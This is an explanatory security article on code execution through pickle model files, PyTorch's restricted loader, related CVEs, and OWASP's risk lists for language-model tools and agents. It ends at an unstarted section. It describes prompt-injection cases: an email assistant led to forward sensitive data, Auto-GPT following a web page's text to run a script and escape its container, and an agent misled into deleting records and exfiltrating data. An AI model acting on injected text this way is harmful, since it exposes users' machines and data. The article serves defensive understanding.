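# Remote code execution through unsafe model files and insecure language-model tools

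## What does it mean for a model file or a language model to run code on your computer?

People share machine-learning models as files. A developer downloads one from a public site, and a program loads it to classify pictures or answer questions. Many language models also use *tools*, which are functions outside the model that fetch a web page, edit a document or run a command. Both model files and tools can let an attacker run instructions on a computer without the owner's consent. This can happen as soon as a program opens a model file, or after a language model with tools reads an email or web page that the attacker wrote.

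### Arbitrary and remote code execution

Arbitrary code execution means that an attacker can make a program run instructions of the attacker's choice. The attacker can then do anything the program itself could do, unlike with a more limited bug that only lets an outsider crash the program or read one particular file. Remote code execution (RCE) is arbitrary code execution by someone with no prior access to the machine, who works through a file, a message or text that the victim's software processes. The attacker does not need to connect to the machine and can instead publish a file and wait for someone to open it.

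The damage injected code can do depends on the program that runs it. The operating system sets a program's permissions by the user account it runs under, regardless of who wrote the code, so injected code gets that account's access to files, stored passwords and keys, and the network. On a developer's laptop, that often includes the credentials for a company's cloud services and source code. The attacker doesn't need administrator rights, because the valuable files already belong to the ordinary user. *Malicious Models*, a guide from the security company 8kSec, explains that an attacker's code in a model file runs with the privileges of whoever loads the model. Trying out a model to see whether it behaves well offers no protection, because the code runs before the model produces any output.

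Language-model tools inherit the user's permissions in the same way. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes widely used security guidance. Its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns that many developers let coding assistants run commands without asking for approval each time, so the assistant acts with the developer's full permissions.

### What a published model contains

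The word "model" suggests one large file of numbers. What a publisher uploads is normally a folder, the model repository, with several kinds of file in it:

- the weights, which are the numbers that training produced and which take up nearly all the space;
- a configuration file, which records the model's design, such as how many layers it has;
- for a language model, a tokenizer, which converts text into the integers that the model processes and back again;
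- often a chat template, which lays out a conversation as the single run of text that the model reads;
- sometimes Python code, which defines a design that the standard software does not yet support.

A program saves a trained model by turning objects in its memory into bytes. Deserialization is the reverse step, which rebuilds objects in memory from bytes in a file or message. In some file formats, the bytes only describe values, such as a grid of numbers. In others, they also include instructions for rebuilding the objects, and those instructions can name functions to call. Pickle, Python's built-in format and long a common way to store models, allows such instructions. *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, explains that an attacker can insert malicious instructions into a harmless pickle file that holds a model, and then only needs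 to get the victim to load it. Trail of Bits lists phishing, intercepting the download and compromising a supplier among the usual ways to do this.

### How a language model calls a tool

A language model takes in text and produces text. The output may be ordinary prose, a table or program code, according to *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025), a report for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. None of these does anything until other software acts on it, usually through a tool call. The application first sends the model the name, purpose and arguments of each available tool. A call then has four steps.

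1. The model writes a structured request, typically in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled values. A request for a forecast might read `{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Oslo"}}`.
2. The application parses the request: it separates it from the rest of the output, looks up the tool of that name and reads the arguments.
3. The function runs.
4. The application adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there.

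The danger lies in the third step. A function that looks up the weather in Oslo can do little harm even with odd arguments, but one that passes its argument to a shell (the program that interprets typed commands) can do anything the user could do at a keyboard. Some vendors run tools on their own servers, which moves the risk off the user's computer, but a coding assistant on a laptop usually runs its tools on that laptop.

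An agent is a language model that repeats this cycle to carry out a task. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes how such a system feeds the output of earlier calls into later ones. Each tool's result therefore becomes part of the input for the model's next request, and that result may contain text from any source.

Prompt injection exploits this with text that the model reads and follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The first version of OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications (2023) distinguished direct injection, in which the attacker types to the model and overrides the developer's instructions, from indirect injection, in which the text arrives through an outside source. Both are possible because instructions and data reach the model as one sequence of text, with no dependable boundary between them. In an example from OWASP's 2025 guidance, a crafted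 message leads an assistant that summarises email to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward what it finds to the attacker. No foreign code runs in that case. Prompt injection leads to code execution only if the model has access to a tool that can run code.

Language models have gained access to more tools with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Before MCP, developers generally wrote a separate connector for each combination of application and service. Under MCP, a program that offers tools (a server) describes them in a common format. Any AI application that follows the standard (a client) can pass those descriptions to its model and send the model's requests to the server. The server may run on a remote machine, or the client may start it on the user's computer. In either case, someone other than the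 application's developer may have written the tool and its description.

### What the two routes have in common

Loading a model file and asking an assistant to read a web page are very different tasks for the user, but both pass material from an untrusted source to software that interprets it as instructions. The loader interprets a model file. With a language-model tool, the material is often interpreted twice. First the language model treats a stranger's text as a request, and then a shell or a programming language treats the model's output as a command.

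Model-file loaders and language models need different defences. A loader follows fixed rules, so the same file has the same effect each time, and a programmer can in principle list exactly which operations to allow. A language model may ignore an injected instruction nine times and follow it the tenth. A limit on what the tool can do still holds when the model follows the instruction, unlike a limit that relies on the model's judgement.

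### CVE, CVSS and CWE

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public scheme that gives each known software vulnerability an identifier made up of a year and a number, so that everyone can tell they are discussing the same bug. Another public scheme, CVSS (the Common Vulnerability Scoring System), rates severity from 0 to 10, with scores of 9.0 and above counted as critical. Its inputs include how an attacker reaches the flaw, whether a user has to do something first, and how badly a successful attack harms the secrecy, integrity and availability of the system. The base score, which advisories usually quote, does not measure how likely an attack is. Scorers commonly mark a malicious file as a "local" attack because the vulnerable program reads it from the victim's own disk, which can confuse readers when the advisory's title includes "remote code execution".

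CWE (the Common Weakness Enumeration) sorts flaws by the kind of mistake behind them. Three of its classes matter most here:

- CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data. A program rebuilds objects from bytes that an outsider could have written, without adequate checks. Loading a malicious pickle file is a typical case.
- CWE-78, operating-system command injection. A program pastes outside input into a command without neutralising the characters that have a special meaning to the shell. Suppose it builds a command from `ls`, which lists a folder, and a folder name. If someone supplies `photos; date` as the name, the shell lists the folder and then runs a second command, which in this harmless example prints the date. CWE-77 is the broader class, for command interpreters of any kind.
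- CWE-94, code injection. Outside input ends up inside program code that the software then runs, such as a Python expression or a template.

These classes are common in software built around language models. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) collected 295 security advisories from GitHub's public database that mentioned language-model components and were dated between January 2025 and January 2026. CWE-94 appeared most often, 24 times, followed by CWE-502 and CWE-77 with 22 each, then CWE-78 and a web-page flaw with 19 each. Of the 162 advisories for packages on PyPI, the main Python package index, 100 were rated high or critical. The collection is rough because it came from a keyword search, and 35 of the advisories concerned software with little connection to language models. It also covers only disclosed flaws.

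Shifat and colleagues found no weakness class new to language-model software, so defenders can still use the known remedies for injection and unsafe deserialization. This result is partly expected, because the people who file advisories choose CWE labels from an existing catalogue, and a new kind of mistake would most likely appear under an old label. The researchers also argue that these labels describe the defect in the code but leave out the model's part in reaching it. In one of their cases, an attacker's prompt shaped the arguments of a tool call, and the software passed them unchecked to an interface that executed them.

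### OWASP's categories for models, tools and agents

OWASP's lists of the ten main risks for language-model applications cover that missing part, although they treat tools differently in each edition. An early draft (OWASP, 2023) ranked "Insecure Plugins" tenth, "plugin" being the usual word for a tool at the time. In version 1.0, from August 2023, the entry was called "Insecure Plugin Design" and ranked seventh.

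OWASP's *LLM07* described carelessly built plugins. The model called plugins automatically, and many of them accepted free text from it without checking type or content, so an attacker could craft a request with effects as severe as remote code execution. OWASP's examples of faulty designs included plugins that took raw programming statements as input and plugins that treated everything the model wrote as though the user had written it. The remedies were mostly ordinary good programming practice: separate, typed parameters with range checks, the fewest possible privileges, and a person's confirmation before any sensitive action. The entry covered plugins that developers write themselves, while OWASP classed third-party plugins under supply-chain risk.

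The 2025 edition no longer has a plugin entry. It covers plugin risks mainly under excessive agency, with separate entries for unsafe use of the model's output and for compromised outside components.

| Risk | 2023 list | 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | LLM01 | LLM01 |
| Insecure (2025: improper) output handling | LLM02 | LLM05 |
| Supply chain | LLM05 | LLM03 |
| Insecure plugin design | LLM07 | no separate entry |
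| Excessive agency | LLM08 | LLM06 |

Anyone reading older material can easily misread the numbers, because LLM07 in the 2025 list refers to the leakage of system prompts, the developer's standing instructions to a model.

OWASP changed the guidance as well as the numbering. Under excessive agency, it asks whether the model should have a given tool at all, and attributes the risk to too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy. Its example is an application that needs to write some output to a file. A developer could give the model a tool that runs shell commands, which would write the file but could also run any other command. A tool that can only write files would do the job with far less risk. 2023-style input checks help less here because a shell tool runs commands even when it works as intended.

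Shifat and colleagues also sorted a random sample of 100 of their advisories by the 2025 categories. Supply chain applied to 44, excessive agency to 20 and prompt injection to 18, and 37 advisories fell under more than one category. Seven combined prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency, which together form the full path from a stranger's text to an executed action. Sorting advisories this way takes judgement, but two annotators working separately agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

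Excessive agency rose to third place in the 2026 edition, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Plugins did not regain an entry. OWASP (2026) says it tested its experts' views against thousands of real incidents for this edition, so the ranking reflects somewhat more than expert opinion, but it still does not measure how often an attack succeeds.

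In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released a separate list of risks for agents that gives code execution its own category, ASI05, "Unexpected Code Execution". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarizes the category as covering agents that generate or run unsafe code or commands without proper isolation or review. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), slides by one of the list's two leaders, includes both shell commands and unsafe deserialization in agents, so the category covers both routes described above. Sotiropoulos's example is Auto-GPT, an open-source agent. In a demonstration by the firm Positive Security, Auto-GPT browsed to a page an attacker controlled, followed text there telling it to download and run a script, and ended up giving the attacker control of the machine outside the container meant to isolate it.

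ASI05 does not cover all the harm an agent can do with its tools. Sotiropoulos describes another agent that has permission to delete old records. A crafted request misleads it into treating valid records as old. The agent deletes them and sends a copy of the data outside the organisation, using only tools it was allowed to use. OWASP classifies this as ASI02, "Tool Misuse and Exploitation". The attacker runs no code of their own, so a defence that looks only for foreign code would miss the attack.

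## How can opening a pickle file execute a command?

The instructions in a pickle file can call Python functions by name. Pickle needs these calls to rebuild anything more complicated than numbers, text and lists, but a file can also call a function that passes a command to the shell. Python's *pickle* documentation warns that malicious data can execute arbitrary code during loading, and advises against loading anything that could have come from an untrusted source.

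### The pickle machine

Loading takes place in a small interpreter inside Python, the pickle machine. It reads the file from beginning to end, one instruction at a time. Each instruction is a one-byte code, or opcode, sometimes followed by a value such as a number or a piece of text. The machine keeps objects in two places:

- The stack is a pile of objects. Most opcodes either put an object on top or take objects off the top.
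- The memo is a numbered store. The machine copies an object there so that a later instruction can fetch it again, for instance when a list contains the same object twice.

The last opcode is always STOP. Whatever object is on top of the stack at that point becomes the result of the load.

According to Python's annotated list of opcodes, the machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, and it executes each opcode once, in order. A few opcodes, however, pass work to callables (functions or classes that a program can invoke by name), which have none of these limits. Five opcodes matter most for running a command.

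| Opcode | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Reads the names of a module and a callable from the file, imports the module if necessary, and puts the callable on the stack |
| STACK_GLOBAL | Does the same, but takes the two names from the stack |
| REDUCE | Takes a callable and its arguments off the stack, calls it, and puts the returned value on the stack |
| NEWOBJ | Takes a class and arguments off the stack and creates an object by calling the class's `__new__` method |
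| BUILD | Takes saved attributes off the stack and restores them to the object underneath, through the object's `__setstate__` method if it has one |

A pickle file contains the names of functions and classes but not their code. According to Python's documentation, loading fails unless the computer already has the modules that define them. This lets users fix a bug in a class and still load objects they saved with the older version. It also means that a malicious file may contain no hostile program code, because the attacker only has to name a function that the victim already has. Python's standard library, which comes with every normal installation, includes several functions that run commands.

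### How an object writes a call into the file

When a program saves an object, pickle calls the object's `__reduce__` method to get instructions for rebuilding it. The method usually returns a tuple, which is a fixed sequence of values. Its first two values are a callable and a tuple of arguments for it. Pickle writes the callable's name and the arguments into the file and adds a REDUCE opcode.

Machine-learning software has good reasons to use `__reduce__`. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary library with a `Tensor` class (a tensor is a grid of numbers) that keeps its numbers in a separate file. The class's `__reduce__` method returns the file's name and a function that reads the file. When someone loads the pickle, the machine calls that function, which reads the numbers and returns a complete tensor.

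The `__reduce__` method runs on the computer that saves the object. The computer that loads the file receives only the resulting call, so an attacker can write a class just to produce a malicious file, and the victim doesn't need to have that class. An attacker can also skip `__reduce__` and write the opcodes by hand.

Most classes do not define their own `__reduce__` method. For an ordinary object, pickle writes NEWOBJ to create an empty instance of the class and BUILD to restore its attributes. Loading the object doesn't run the class's `__init__` method, but it may run other code from the class. For example, the `TextReader` class in Python's documentation reads a text file line by line. Pickle can't store an open file, so the class saves only the file's name and the current line number. During loading, BUILD calls the class's `__setstate__` method, which reopens the file and reads forward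 to the right line. Even a pickle with no malicious code can therefore open files on the user's disk while it loads.

### A date, opcode by opcode

Python's `date` class is a simple example of a class with its own `__reduce__` method. The method, which Storchaka restored in *Issue #28752* (2016), a change to Python's source code, packs a date into four bytes. The year takes two bytes, because one byte can only hold numbers up to 255, and the month and day take one each. For `datetime.date(2026, 12, 4)`, the bytes are 7, 234, 12 and 4 (`07 EA 0C 04` in hexadecimal), since 2026 is 7 × 256 + 234. The method returns the `date` class as the callable and these four bytes as its only argument.

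The saved file is 43 bytes long under protocol 4, the default version of the format from Python 3.8 to 3.13. The machine processes it as follows.

| Opcode and value | What happens | Stack afterwards (top at the right) |
|---|---|---|
| PROTO 4 | The file declares its protocol version | empty |
| FRAME 32 | The loader learns that the next 32 bytes form one block, which it can read in advance | empty |
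| SHORT_BINUNICODE "datetime" | The machine adds a piece of text | "datetime" |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE "date" | The machine adds a second piece of text | "datetime", "date" |
| STACK_GLOBAL | The machine removes both texts, imports the module `datetime` and adds its class `date` | class `date` |
| SHORT_BINBYTES 07 EA 0C 04 | The machine adds the four bytes | class `date`, 07 EA 0C 04 |
| TUPLE1 | The machine wraps the top item in a tuple, since REDUCE expects one | class `date`, (07 EA 0C 04) |
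| REDUCE | The machine removes both items, calls `date` with the four bytes and adds the result | the date 4 December 2026 |
| STOP | The machine removes the date and returns it to the program | empty |

The file also contains six MEMOIZE opcodes, one after each row from the first SHORT_BINUNICODE to REDUCE. Each copies the top of the stack into the memo without changing the stack. Nothing in this file uses those copies, but pickle routinely writes these opcodes in case later data refers back to the same object.

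The `date` class normally expects a year, a month and a day as three separate numbers, so Python's source code has a special branch, with the comment "Pickle support", for a call with a single four-byte value. That branch first checks that the third byte is a possible month. This check is in the `date` class, not in the pickle machine, so a function with no checks of its own would receive whatever argument was in the file.

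The command `python -m pickletools`, followed by a file's name, prints a similar listing of the file's opcodes without executing them. The command `python -m pickle`, however, loads the file to display its contents, so Python's documentation recommends `pickletools` for files from untrusted sources.

### Why the format does not separate a date from a command

In the date example, STACK_GLOBAL looked up "datetime" and "date". If the text were "os" and "system" instead, the same opcodes would make the machine import Python's operating-system module and fetch a function that passes text to the shell. Python's documentation includes a harmless demonstration in which the command only prints "hello world". The program that loads this data gets back 0, the shell's code for a command that succeeded.

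The file does not distinguish callables that rebuild data from callables that run commands. REDUCE calls whatever callable is on the stack, and the machine does not check whether the returned value is the kind of object the program expected. A rule that allowed only classes or only functions would not solve the problem, because legitimate files call both, as the date and tensor examples show.

Up to Python 2.2, REDUCE refused to call a function unless its developer had registered it as safe or given it a special marker. Python 2.3, released in 2003, dropped this check. According to comments in Python's opcode list, nobody had done enough security analysis to guarantee that untrusted pickles were safe, and no use of pickle justified the effort. Since then, developers who want to limit what a pickle file can call have had to replace the function that looks up names. PyTorch, a widely used library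 for building neural networks, does this in its `weights_only` mode.

Checking the loaded object afterwards does not help, because the load function returns only when the machine reaches STOP, and by then every call in the file has already run. A failed load can also do harm. If a file is damaged halfway through, Python raises an error at that point, but the calls before it have already run.

A pickle file can contain an extra call along with all the instructions for a genuine model, so the user may still get exactly the object they wanted. In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) illustrated this by adding a harmless command to the saved file of a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. The command lists the contents of the current folder when someone loads the network.

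### Formats that contain pickle

Many files that contain pickle data don't have "pickle" in their names. Some libraries write a pickle inside a larger archive, and others extend the format.

| File extension | Software that writes it | Where the pickle is |
|---|---|---|
| `.pkl`, `.pickle` | Python's pickle module | The whole file |
| `.pt`, `.pth`, `.bin` | PyTorch | A small file inside a zip archive, with the numbers stored separately beside it |
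| `.joblib` | Joblib, which users of the machine-learning library scikit-learn often choose | The main part of the file, often in compressed form |
| `.dill` | Dill, which can save more kinds of Python object than pickle | The whole file |
| `.npy`, `.npz` | NumPy, the basic Python library for arrays of numbers | Only in arrays whose elements are Python objects |
| `.nemo` | NeMo, Nvidia's toolkit for speech and language models | In the PyTorch weights inside the archive |

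Nearly all the bytes in a PyTorch file are plain numbers. The pickle describes how to assemble them into named tensors and may take up only a few kilobytes of a multi-gigabyte file. That is still ample room for a call like the one in the date example.

NumPy stores ordinary numerical arrays as raw bytes and uses pickle only for arrays whose elements are arbitrary Python objects. Since 2019, its loader has rejected arrays of such objects unless the caller explicitly allows them.

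Extensions are only a rough guide to a file's format. Many unrelated programs use `.bin`, which just means "binary", so Casey and colleagues also checked each file's first bytes. PyTorch's zip archives begin with the letters PK, and pickles in protocol 2 or later begin with the PROTO opcode.

A user's code may load a pickle file without mentioning pickle. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports 22 separate paths from documented loading functions to Python's pickle loader, found by searching the source code of machine-learning libraries and checking it by hand. The paths are in NumPy, Joblib, PyTorch, NeMo, and TensorFlow with its companion library Keras. Each path has its own way of unpacking, decompressing or decoding the data before it reaches pickle. A developer who calls one of these loading functions could easily overlook that it uses pickle several steps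 later.

### Why machine learning adopted pickle

Pickle was already part of Python when Python became the main language of machine learning. With a single line of code, a developer can save almost any Python object without first describing its structure. This is particularly useful during training, because resuming an interrupted run requires more than the weights. Casey and colleagues note that PyTorch can also save the model's design and the current state of its training. The safetensors format, by contrast, stores only tensors and simple descriptions.

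Much of this software was not designed for exchanging models between strangers. Liu and colleagues point out that NumPy, Joblib and pickle itself began as general-purpose tools, and that newer libraries now have to support files made with them. They see PyTorch's adoption of pickle as its official format for saving models in 2018 as the decisive moment, because it in effect set the industry standard.

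The risk was already known. Python's developers had given up on checking untrusted pickles in 2003, and Kellas and colleagues trace public warnings about loading arbitrary pickle files back to 2011. But the warnings concerned untrusted data, and researchers who loaded models they had saved themselves faced little risk and found the format convenient. The danger grew when people began to publish pickle files for anyone to download, and by then the format was widely used.

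Several things have since slowed the move away from pickle. Kellas and colleagues mention the familiarity of PyTorch and the difficulty of converting models between formats. Python's developers also promise that newer versions will keep reading old pickles, so they never remove an opcode or change its meaning. Removing REDUCE would break a huge number of harmless files, including any pickled date.

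### How many published models use pickle

Kellas and colleagues measured the use of pickle on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing trained models. They included only model repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, as a rough test of whether people use a model. They identified the file formats in each repository by their extensions. Of their ten measurements, those from January to October 2023 come from two existing datasets, and the team made the rest in August 2024, November 2024 and March 2025. The number of repositories that met the download threshold rose from 2,296 in the first measurement to 16,661 in the last.

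In March 2025, 44.9% of the repositories contained at least one pickle file, and 21% offered their models only as pickle. The pickle-only models included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models and more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel.

Pickle-only repositories had over 400 million downloads a month, and repositories with both pickle and safetensors files had another 1.7 billion. The first figure is a better measure of how much people depend on pickle, because when a repository has both formats, the user's software may never open the pickle file. Hugging Face's Transformers library, for instance, chooses the safetensors copy if there is one. The pickle copy often stays in the repository for older software, and someone can still load it by mistake or out of habit.

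The survey also found that monthly downloads of pickle models were increasing. But the number of repositories in the survey grew about sevenfold over the same period, so the increase does not show that developers increasingly prefer pickle. The figures show how often users have to trust a publisher, a scanner or a restricted loader, but they do not measure how many files are malicious.

Using file extensions could have biased the count in either direction. Kellas and colleagues counted every `.bin` file as pickle, whatever it contained, but put `.ckpt`, `.npy` and `.nemo` files in a category of other formats, although some of these contain pickle too. They say their result fits earlier estimates of 41% to 55%. One of the studies behind that range is by Casey and colleagues, who inspected the contents of files from the 4,023 most downloaded repositories in March 2024. The rough agreement suggests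 that relying on extensions did not badly distort the later survey's result. Its last measurement is from March 2025, though, and the share may have changed considerably since.

### Pickle messages between computers

Pickle can also carry messages between running programs, in which case an attacker does not need a model file. According to Python's documentation, a program can send pickled bytes across a network. Liu and colleagues write that pickle is commonly used for communication between processes and for remote procedure calls, in which one program calls a function in another.

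An inference server is a program that keeps a model in memory and answers requests from many users. A large model may need several graphics processors, sometimes in several computers, and the processes that run it constantly exchange messages. Pickle lets a developer send any Python object with one line of code and receive it with another, but the receiving process loads whatever arrives. An outsider who can reach the socket (the network endpoint where the process receives messages) can send a pickle containing a function call, which runs when the process loads it. The victim does not have to download or open anything.

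In 2025, the security company Oligo reported a group of such flaws in inference software under the name ShadowMQ. The affected projects included Meta's Llama Stack, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, and the open-source servers vLLM and SGLang. They used ZeroMQ, a messaging system whose Python library has a function, `recv_pyobj`, that receives and unpickles a message in one step. The unsafe pattern spread partly because developers had copied code between projects.

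Two vLLM security advisories from 2025 show how much the danger depends on who can send the messages. CVE-2025-32444, which received the maximum CVSS score of 10, affected an optional connection to Mooncake, a system that moves a model's cached data between computers. The sockets that accepted pickled messages listened on every network interface, so anyone who could reach them over the network could run code on the machine. The maintainers fixed this in version 0.8.5.

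CVE-2025-30165, with a severity score of 8, affected installations that spread one model over several computers. The secondary computers connected to a main one and unpickled what it sent. An attacker first had to take over the main computer, or impersonate it on the local network, and could then spread to the others. The maintainers decided not to fix the flaw because it affected only an older engine that they had already switched off by default.

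Python's documentation suggests using HMAC, a method that combines a message with a secret key, to sign data that might be tampered with. A server that checks the signature before unpickling can reject messages from strangers who reach its socket. But the signature only proves that the sender has the key. In an installation like the one in CVE-2025-30165, the main computer would need the key to do its job, so an attacker who controlled it could also sign malicious messages. Sending JSON avoids this problem because loading JSON doesn't call functions named in the data. However, the developer then has to write code to convert objects that pickle can handle but JSON cannot represent.

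## Do restricted loaders make pickle files safe?

A restricted loader reads pickle files but lets them call only the functions and classes on an allowlist. The main example in machine learning is PyTorch's `weights_only` mode. It blocks the simplest attack, in which a file names a function that runs shell commands. But it also rejects many harmless models, and the security researcher Ji'an Zhou has found two serious flaws in it.

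### How `weights_only` changes the pickle machine

PyTorch programs open saved models with the function `torch.load`. With the setting `weights_only=True`, this function uses PyTorch's own pickle machine, which supports only some of the opcodes. Debian's copy of *_weights_only_unpickler.py* from PyTorch 2.6.0 shows how this machine handles the opcodes that matter most for running a command.

| Opcode | Python's pickle machine | PyTorch's restricted machine |
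|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Imports the named module and fetches the callable | Looks up the name in a fixed dictionary and never imports anything |
| STACK_GLOBAL | Does the same with names from the stack | Stops with an error |
| REDUCE | Calls whatever callable is on the stack | Calls it only if it is on the allowlist |
| NEWOBJ | Creates an object of any class | Creates objects only of classes on the allowlist |
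| BUILD | Restores the attributes of any object | Restores them only for types on the allowlist |

The change to GLOBAL provides most of the protection. If a file names `os.system`, the restricted machine stops before calling anything because that name isn't in its dictionary. The ban on imports also helps, because importing a Python module runs its code, even if nothing calls its functions.

The built-in allowlist contains PyTorch's types for tensors and numbers, about a dozen functions that reassemble tensors, and a few basic Python classes such as `set`. This is enough to load a state dict, which is a table of a model's weights with a name for each tensor, but not the pickled date in the previous section. The restricted machine would stop at that file's second opcode, FRAME, which it does not support, and `datetime.date` is not on the allowlist either. The loader rejects any file that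 uses an unsupported opcode or a name outside the allowlist, whether or not the file is malicious.

Users can add callables to the allowlist, either permanently or for a single load. PyTorch's documentation page *Serialization semantics* describes a helper function that lists the extra callables a file needs without running the file, although it can miss types created only during loading. Users should add a callable only after checking its code, because an attacker's file can then call it with any arguments. The loader refuses names from four modules, including `os` and `sys`, even if a user tries to add them.

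PyTorch added the `weights_only` option in version 1.13, in 2022, and made it the default in version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025 with a warning that the change would break some existing code (PyTorch, 2025). *BC-Breaking Change*, mikaylagawarecki's forum post announcing the new default, illustrates the danger of the old one with a report that a ByteDance intern had planted remote code execution exploits in checkpoints (files that record a model's state during training).

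### Which models the restricted loader rejects

Developers who save only a state dict should notice no difference. But PyTorch can also save a model as a complete Python object, and the restricted loader rejects these files because they refer to the class of every layer. Files with NumPy arrays or custom tensor types also fail to load until the user extends the allowlist. For old checkpoints that contain a complete model, PyTorch recommends `weights_only=False`. This restores ordinary unpickling, so it is reasonable only if the user trusts the source.

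Kellas and colleagues measured how often this problem arises on Hugging Face. They took the 1,500 most popular of the 4,553 pickle-only repositories in their survey. They used Fickling, a tool from Trail of Bits, to list the callables in each pickle file without loading it, and compared the lists with PyTorch's default allowlist. They could not download or analyze files from 74 repositories. Of the remaining 1,426, 219 (15.4%) contained at least one file that `weights_only` would reject. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

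The share of models that people cannot use with `weights_only` may be lower than 15.4%, because a repository counts if even one of its files is rejected, and that file is not always the model itself. Kellas and colleagues mention fine-tuned language models whose publishers included an extra pickle file of training settings, which a user can run the model without opening. Only 36 different callables caused all the rejections, and many came from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers, so a slightly longer allowlist might admit many of these files.

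When a load fails, PyTorch's error message suggests either extending the allowlist or setting `weights_only=False`. It warns that the second option can lead to arbitrary code execution, but that option is also much less work. Flair, a library for analysing text, has models that need callables not on PyTorch's allowlist, so its loading function sets `weights_only=False` for all users.

Kellas and colleagues examined `ner-english-fast`, a Flair model with more than a million downloads that finds names of people and places in English text. Hugging Face's scanner marked some of its imports as suspicious. To show that the model was harmless, the researchers had to review its operations by hand and then read Flair's source code to confirm that the library needed them. Few users would do this for every model they download.

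### Two vulnerabilities in `weights_only`

Zhou's first flaw, CVE-2025-32434, let a malicious file run commands even with `weights_only=True`. According to the advisory, reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, PyTorch's documentation described this setting as safe, so careful users relied on it. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in an open vulnerability database, lists the flaw as affecting versions up to 2.5.1, with a severity score of 9.3. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.6.0, which also made `weights_only` the default. The database entry dates from April 2025, almost three months after that release.

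The cause appears to be that `torch.load` used to hand files in TorchScript, another PyTorch model format, to a separate loader. PyTorch now prevents this when `weights_only=True`. If that was the cause, the allowlist worked as intended, but the malicious file never reached it.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, was inside the restricted machine. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes two missing checks, both of which PyTorch fixed in version 2.10.0:

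- The opcode SETITEM takes a key and a value off the stack and stores them in the object underneath. Normal files use it to fill dictionaries. The code in Debian's copy checks that APPEND, the opcode for adding to a list, really has a list to work on, but it has no equivalent check for SETITEM. A malicious file could therefore apply SETITEM to other types of object and corrupt the program's memory.
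- A PyTorch file declares how many numbers each block of tensor data contains, and stores the numbers separately. The loader did not properly check that the declared count matched the data. If a program relies on a count that is too high, it may read or write beyond the end of the block.

Memory corruption can lead to code execution because a program's memory holds the addresses of instructions it will run later. An attacker who overwrites one of those addresses can redirect the program. This is usually much harder than naming `os.system` in a file, and the advisory says only that the flaw could "potentially" lead to arbitrary code execution. GCVE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), a copy of the public record, gives a severity score of 8.8. It also includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which knew of no attacks using the flaw as of 30 January 2026, only three days after the advisory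 came out.

An allowlist limits which functions a file can call, but the pickle machine and the permitted functions may still contain bugs. An attacker could exploit the missing SETITEM check without naming any forbidden function. The risk is greater in PyTorch than in ordinary Python code because much of PyTorch's tensor code is in C++, which does not automatically stop a program from writing outside a block of memory.

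PyTorch's developers no longer present `weights_only` as complete protection. In October 2025, they added a list of the setting's limits to the documentation. The setting doesn't prevent denial of service, in which a file makes a program crash or use up its resources. Memory corruption may still be possible during loading, although the developers try to prevent it. Even a file that loads successfully can produce unexpected objects that corrupt memory later. For example, a program may use a list of positions from the file to build a sparse tensor, which stores only the non-zero numbers. If the program doesn't check those positions, it could write to the wrong part of memory.

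### Software that does not use the restriction

The default setting protects only programs that don't override it. Any library can pass `weights_only=False`, as Flair does, and the library's users may never see that line of code. The default also doesn't apply if a program passes its own pickle module to `torch.load`.

When a program calls `torch.load` without setting `weights_only`, the user's version of PyTorch determines whether the restricted loader is used. Rapid7 describes one such case, CVE-2026-31214, in a script that shrinks checkpoint files. With PyTorch 2.5 or earlier, a malicious checkpoint loaded by the script could run code. From version 2.6, the same call should use the restricted loader, so upgrading PyTorch may fix the script without any edits. CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability disclosure, reported a similar weakness in PyTorch Lightning, a widely used framework for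 training models. Lightning uses `torch.load` for checkpoints, configurations and sometimes other data, but does not require or enforce `weights_only=True`.

PyTorch's restricted loading may not fully cover `torch.export.load`, a separate function for opening models in the newer `.pt2` format. A vulnerability report by ez-lbz (2026), *pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize*, warns that this function has no option to enforce safe loading. According to the report, a setting inside the file or an error during the first attempt to load it can make PyTorch use the ordinary pickle machine. If this is correct, the person who made the file can decide whether the restriction applies.

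OSV's *CVE-2026-4538* (2026) partly supports the report. It confirms a deserialization problem in how PyTorch 2.10.0 loads `.pt2` files, but classes it as a local attack with low impact and a severity score of 1.9. This rating is hard to reconcile with a warning of arbitrary code execution, which normally counts as high impact. In an audit on Hugging Face, *PyTorch PT2 Archive RCE via weights_only=False (Post-fix Bypass)*, a user claims that version 2.12.0 still loads some weights without the restriction, but this is unconfirmed. Until PyTorch's developers settle the question, it is safer to treat a `.pt2` file from a stranger like any other pickle file.

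Users who can't edit a library's code can set the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to 1 before they start the program. According to PyTorch, this forces every call to `torch.load` to use the restricted loader, even if the library's code selects the ordinary one. Models that need other callables, such as Flair's, will then fail to load.

### PickleBall's separate allowlist for each type of model

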